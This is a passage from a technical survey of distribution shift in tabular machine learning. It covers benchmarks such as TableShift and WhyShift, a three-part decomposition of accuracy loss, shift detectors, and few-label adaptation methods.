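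### TableShift

TableShift is a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, education, health and public policy. Each task has a source and a target that differ in a recorded way. The table shows how much accuracy the best tuned boosted-tree model lost on seven of the tasks.

| What the model predicts | What separates source from target | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
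| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability | 14.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues included a task only if good models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on it, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often a change of school or region lowers accuracy.

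They compared 19 methods without target data. No method, including those designed to withstand shifts, consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Source accuracy and the change in the label distribution together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. That figure is less informative than it looks, because all the methods tested on one task face the same change in labels, which leaves only 15 distinct changes. A change in P(y) also doesn't identify the kind of shift. In the toy bank, doubling the number of foreign transactions was a pure covariate shift, yet it raised the fraud rate from 10% to almost 19%.

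### Splitting the loss into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to separate changed inputs from changed labels. The difficulty is that one can compare source and target labels only at inputs that occur in both domains. They therefore define a shared distribution q over inputs, with density

q(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

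where p_S and p_T are the source and target densities. It is high where both are high and zero where either is zero.

Let R_S(x) be the model's expected loss at input x when the label follows the source's P(y|x), and R_T(x) the same with the target's. Then the target loss minus the source loss equals

(E_q[R_S] − E_S[R_S]) + E_q[R_T − R_S] + (E_T[R_T] − E_q[R_T]).

The first bracket is the loss from harder inputs that the source also contained but that are more common in the target. The middle term is the loss from changed labels, with the inputs held fixed. The last bracket is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

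For an invented example, take a bank's fraud model and three ways of paying.

| Payment | Share of source | Share of target | Share of q | Error on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a branch | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Online | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| By app | 0% | 30% | 0% | none | 40% |

The model's error rises from 9% on the source to 23.5% on the target. Over the shared distribution, its error is 10% with source labels and 15% with target labels. Harder familiar inputs therefore account for 10 − 9 = 1 percentage point of the increase, changed labels for 15 − 10 = 5 points, and new inputs for 23.5 − 15 = 8.5 points.

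The densities are unknown for real data, but we can instead use a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, with equal numbers of each. If it gives x a probability π(x) of coming from the target, a source example at x gets the weight π(x) and a target example gets 1 − π(x). The weighted average losses on the source and target examples then estimate E_q[R_S] and E_q[R_T], respectively. These weights never exceed 1, so a rare example can't get the enormous weight that importance weighting might give it.

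Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data, predicting who has a job, with shifts whose cause they knew.

| Source and target | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels | New or rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia and Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25, then all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people up to 25, then all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

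The figures are percentage points, with standard errors of at most 1.3. In each row, the largest term matches the kind of shift that Cai and colleagues had built in. As a remedy, adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. In the last row, the remedy was to reweight the source data by age, which raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%.

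The split between the two input terms is less reliable, and Cai and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary. In the last row, most of the loss of accuracy is attributed to new or rare inputs. That would normally suggest collecting more data, but reweighting the existing data was enough.

### How often is it the labels?

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), used this decomposition in WhyShift, a testbed built from US census and traffic data. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly moving from one state or city to another. Among 169 source-target pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, changed labels accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.)

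The next table lists their seven main settings. The last column is the R² of a straight line fitted to all the models' source and target accuracies.

| Task and shift | Loss, in points | Share from changed labels | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
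| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The two settings with little label change have the tightest lines. This is suggestive, but one of the two is synthetic. Liu and colleagues found so few natural shifts dominated by changes in inputs that they made one by resampling people by age. Among the other five settings, those where changed labels account for a larger share of the accuracy loss do not tend to have looser lines.

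In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues report a clear linear trend between source and target accuracy, which seems to contradict this. But they pooled 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in the source is usually easy in the target too. WhyShift compares models within a single pair of domains, which is the comparison someone choosing a model needs.

The 87.2% describes large losses in a few kinds of data, not the frequency of concept shift in general. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, in August 2025 to cover 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(y|x) were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

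A case study supports the idea that missing variables cause the loss of accuracy. The income model's errors in Puerto Rico were concentrated among college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered and added each person's English proficiency, taken from the census, as a feature. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not significantly improve transfer from California to South Dakota, so a variable that explains one shift may be useless for another.

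Images differ from tables because a picture usually contains most of what determines its label. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann et al., 2023) contrasts the appearance of dogs, which stays the same across datasets, with people's purchases, which changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Image labels can still vary if annotators disagree or definitions change, but this is less common than a missing column in a table.

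Cai and colleagues' analysis of satellite images fits this contrast. They applied the decomposition to the features in a network's last hidden layer, with images from before 2013 as the source and from 2016 onwards as the target. For a normally trained network, changed labels accounted for −0.04 points of a 7.4-point loss. DANN, a method that trains the features to look the same in both domains, reduced the loss due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7 but raised the loss due to changed labels to 5.3, so the total hardly changed. Each image still had the same label, but DANN had probably given the same features to images with different labels when it made the two sets of features match.

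### What the decomposition cannot separate

The method needs enough labelled target examples to measure the model's loss, but it doesn't need enough to train a new model. The source and target supports must also overlap, so q would not exist in the engineering simulations with separate parameter ranges. If the overlap is small, the estimates depend on the few examples inside it.

Even when the source and target data overlap well, some losses have no clear cause. The fraud model gets 40% of app payments wrong, and the decomposition attributes all of this error to new inputs. The rule linking payments to fraud may also have changed between source and target, but the source data contain no labeled app payments to check this against.

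The middle term also measures a change in loss, not a change in labels. If new labels make the model 10 points worse on online payments and 10 points better in branches, the two effects cancel and the term is zero.

The answer also depends on the choice of factorisation. In the toy bank's label shift, fraud fell from 10% to 2% of transactions and the error fell from 5.5% to 5.1%. Decomposing by inputs gives a rise of 2.8 points from changed labels and a fall of 3.2 from changed inputs. Cai and colleagues also allow decomposing by label, with the label replacing x in the formulas. The model still misses 10% of frauds and flags 5% of honest transactions, so this decomposition attributes the entire change to the class proportions. Both decompositions are arithmetically correct, but the second is much more useful.

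The method also applies only to losses that are averages over examples, so it can't be applied to the error of the worst-off group, which can be much higher than the average. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN's mean accuracy was 79.6% within three US states and 78.2% when it was transferred between them, but its worst-group accuracy was 66.8% and 64.2%. One version of the paper's adaptation method raised worst-group accuracy for transfers between states to 68.3% on average, but lowered it by 5.4 points for the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan.

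Most importantly for transfer, the decomposition describes the source-only error but gives little information about the error left after adaptation. In the box tasks P(x) never changes, so q is the same uniform distribution and the whole loss comes from changed labels, whether the box moves, turns or swaps its inside and outside. A random translation of a cube-shaped box lowers a perfect source model's accuracy by about 24 points on average. Flipping a quarter of the target labels, including those in the test set, would lower it by 25. The decomposition would be almost the same in both cases, although adaptation can remove most of the first loss and none of the second.

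### Why unlabelled target data are not enough

Suppose a bank has a labelled source sample and any number of unlabelled target transactions, whose inputs are distributed exactly as in the source. The relationship between inputs and labels might be unchanged in the target, or every label might be flipped. The bank would have the same data in both cases, so any procedure must give the same estimate of the model's target error. If the source error is 5%, the true target error is 5% in the first case and 95% in the second, so the estimate is wrong by at least 45 points in one of them.

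To estimate the target error, the bank needs an assumption rather than more data or a better algorithm. If P(y|x) is fixed, the bank can estimate the error by reweighting the source, provided that the source covers the target. It can't test this assumption without target labels, just as it can't estimate the λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound without them.

Modern monitoring methods have the same limit. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduced CALD, a detector for tabular foundation models. CALD briefly trains the last part of the model to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled source examples. This is easier when the new batch is unlike the source, so an unusually low loss on the labelled examples triggers an alarm. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and gave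 fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

However, CALD's null hypothesis is that the new inputs come from the source's input distribution, which remains true under a pure concept shift. With a 5% test level and 99 calibration runs, the chance of a false alarm is provably at most 6%. The chance of detecting a pure concept shift is therefore also at most 6%, even if every label has flipped.

Mougan and colleagues instead monitor explanations, which measure how much each feature contributes to each prediction. This can reveal changes that a feature-by-feature check misses, such as a new correlation between two features. But an explanation depends only on the model and the inputs, so it can't reveal a pure concept shift either, and Mougan and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

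### Adapting with a few labels

Labels are necessary, but the number needed may vary. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a few labels help, using three census tasks with 2,550 pairs of source and target states each. They wrote each table row as text ("The [feature name] is [value]") and used a language model to turn it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings from the source state, then fine-tuned it on 32 labelled people from the target state.

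They counted how often their method was the best of all those tested, ignoring pairs where the top two were within one point.

| Task | Embeddings, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

These percentages are win rates, not accuracies, and leaving out close comparisons makes them look more decisive. On public insurance, fine-tuning improved performance by an average of only 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs but by 5.4 points on the 500 worst pairs, so the labels were most useful where the shift was severe.

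Both versions also used 32 target labels to choose settings, so the fine-tuned network used 64 in total. To check whether the extra labels explained the benefit, Zeng and colleagues tried using all 64 to choose settings. Splitting them between choosing settings and fine-tuning was still better on two of the three tasks. Whether they fine-tuned all the network's weights or only a few made little difference.

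An embedding can't restore a missing variable, because everything it contains about a person was already in the row. But it might place similar people close together, so that a few labels are enough to correct the predictions for many others.

Tabular foundation models have not solved the problem. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2 with boosted trees on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate under both kinds of shift, but by a smaller margin under covariate shift. However, the two kinds of shift were tested on different datasets, so the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

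*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models, including TabPFN v2 and three later versions, on three TableShift tasks without adapting them to the target. ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by 0.003 to 0.060. The losses were largest on the childhood lead task and smallest on the voting task.

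Loza and colleagues classify the loan task as label shift. But ROC-AUC compares positives with negatives, so it doesn't depend on how common each class is. A pure label shift would therefore leave a fixed model's ROC-AUC unchanged. The drop on the loan task suggests that something else also changed, which is plausible when the domains differ in estimated risk.

Pretraining a model to expect shifts has had limited success so far. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic tables in which the process generating the data changes over time. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it made results measurably worse on three of the 14 datasets, and every shift that had been harmful was still harmful.

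Real tables can also lose columns, for example when a sensor fails, and none of the box tasks resembles this. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate problem from distribution shift because the feature space itself changes. In the TabPFN v2 study, altering 20% of the features lowered average accuracy on two-class tasks by 4.3 points for TabPFN v2, 3.5 for CatBoost and 7.6 for XGBoost.

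### From a measured shift to a synthetic one

Decomposing the loss of accuracy could help researchers choose synthetic tests that resemble a particular real shift. If most of the loss comes from inputs that are familiar but harder, they can resample the source data to make those inputs more common. If it comes from new inputs, they can train without one region and test on it, as Cai and colleagues did with age.

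If changed labels are responsible, the next step is to find where they changed. Liu and colleagues fit one model to the source and another to the target, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and then train a shallow decision tree to predict where the two disagree. Each leaf is a box in the input space, so it is easy to turn into a synthetic concept shift. The boxes are also good places to collect labels. When models were transferred from California to Puerto Rico, adding 250 target examples from the riskiest region improved them more than adding 250 random ones.

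*Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) describes changes in the inputs with a simple map from source inputs to target inputs. The map might shift only a few features, or move each of several clusters by its own fixed amount. Such a map gives a realistic direction and size for a synthetic translation. However, many maps can fit the same data and still imply different target labels. For example, if inputs are uniform from 0 to 1 in both domains, leaving them unchanged fits perfectly, and so does replacing x with 1 − x. If the source positives lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and labels move with their inputs, the first map keeps the positives in that range, while the second moves them to between 0.3 and 0.6.

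Researchers can also compare kinds of shift at equal severity. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a tabular foundation model, creates label shifts by giving each class a random weight and scaling the weights until the KL divergence between the new and old class proportions is 0.1. But shifts of the same statistical distance can cause very different losses, so matching shifts by the loss they cause in an unadapted model may be more informative.

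Testing each change separately would still miss how they combine. Suppose a model has the same error on all payments, and then the labels change only for online payments, raising the model's error on them by 10 points. If online payments make up 10% of the total, overall error rises by 1 point. If their share instead grows to 50% with no change in labels, overall error stays the same. If both happen, it rises by 5 points. The decomposition would attribute about 2 of these points to changed labels and 3 to changed inputs, but a researcher who simulated the two changes one at a time and added the results would predict a total rise of 1 point.
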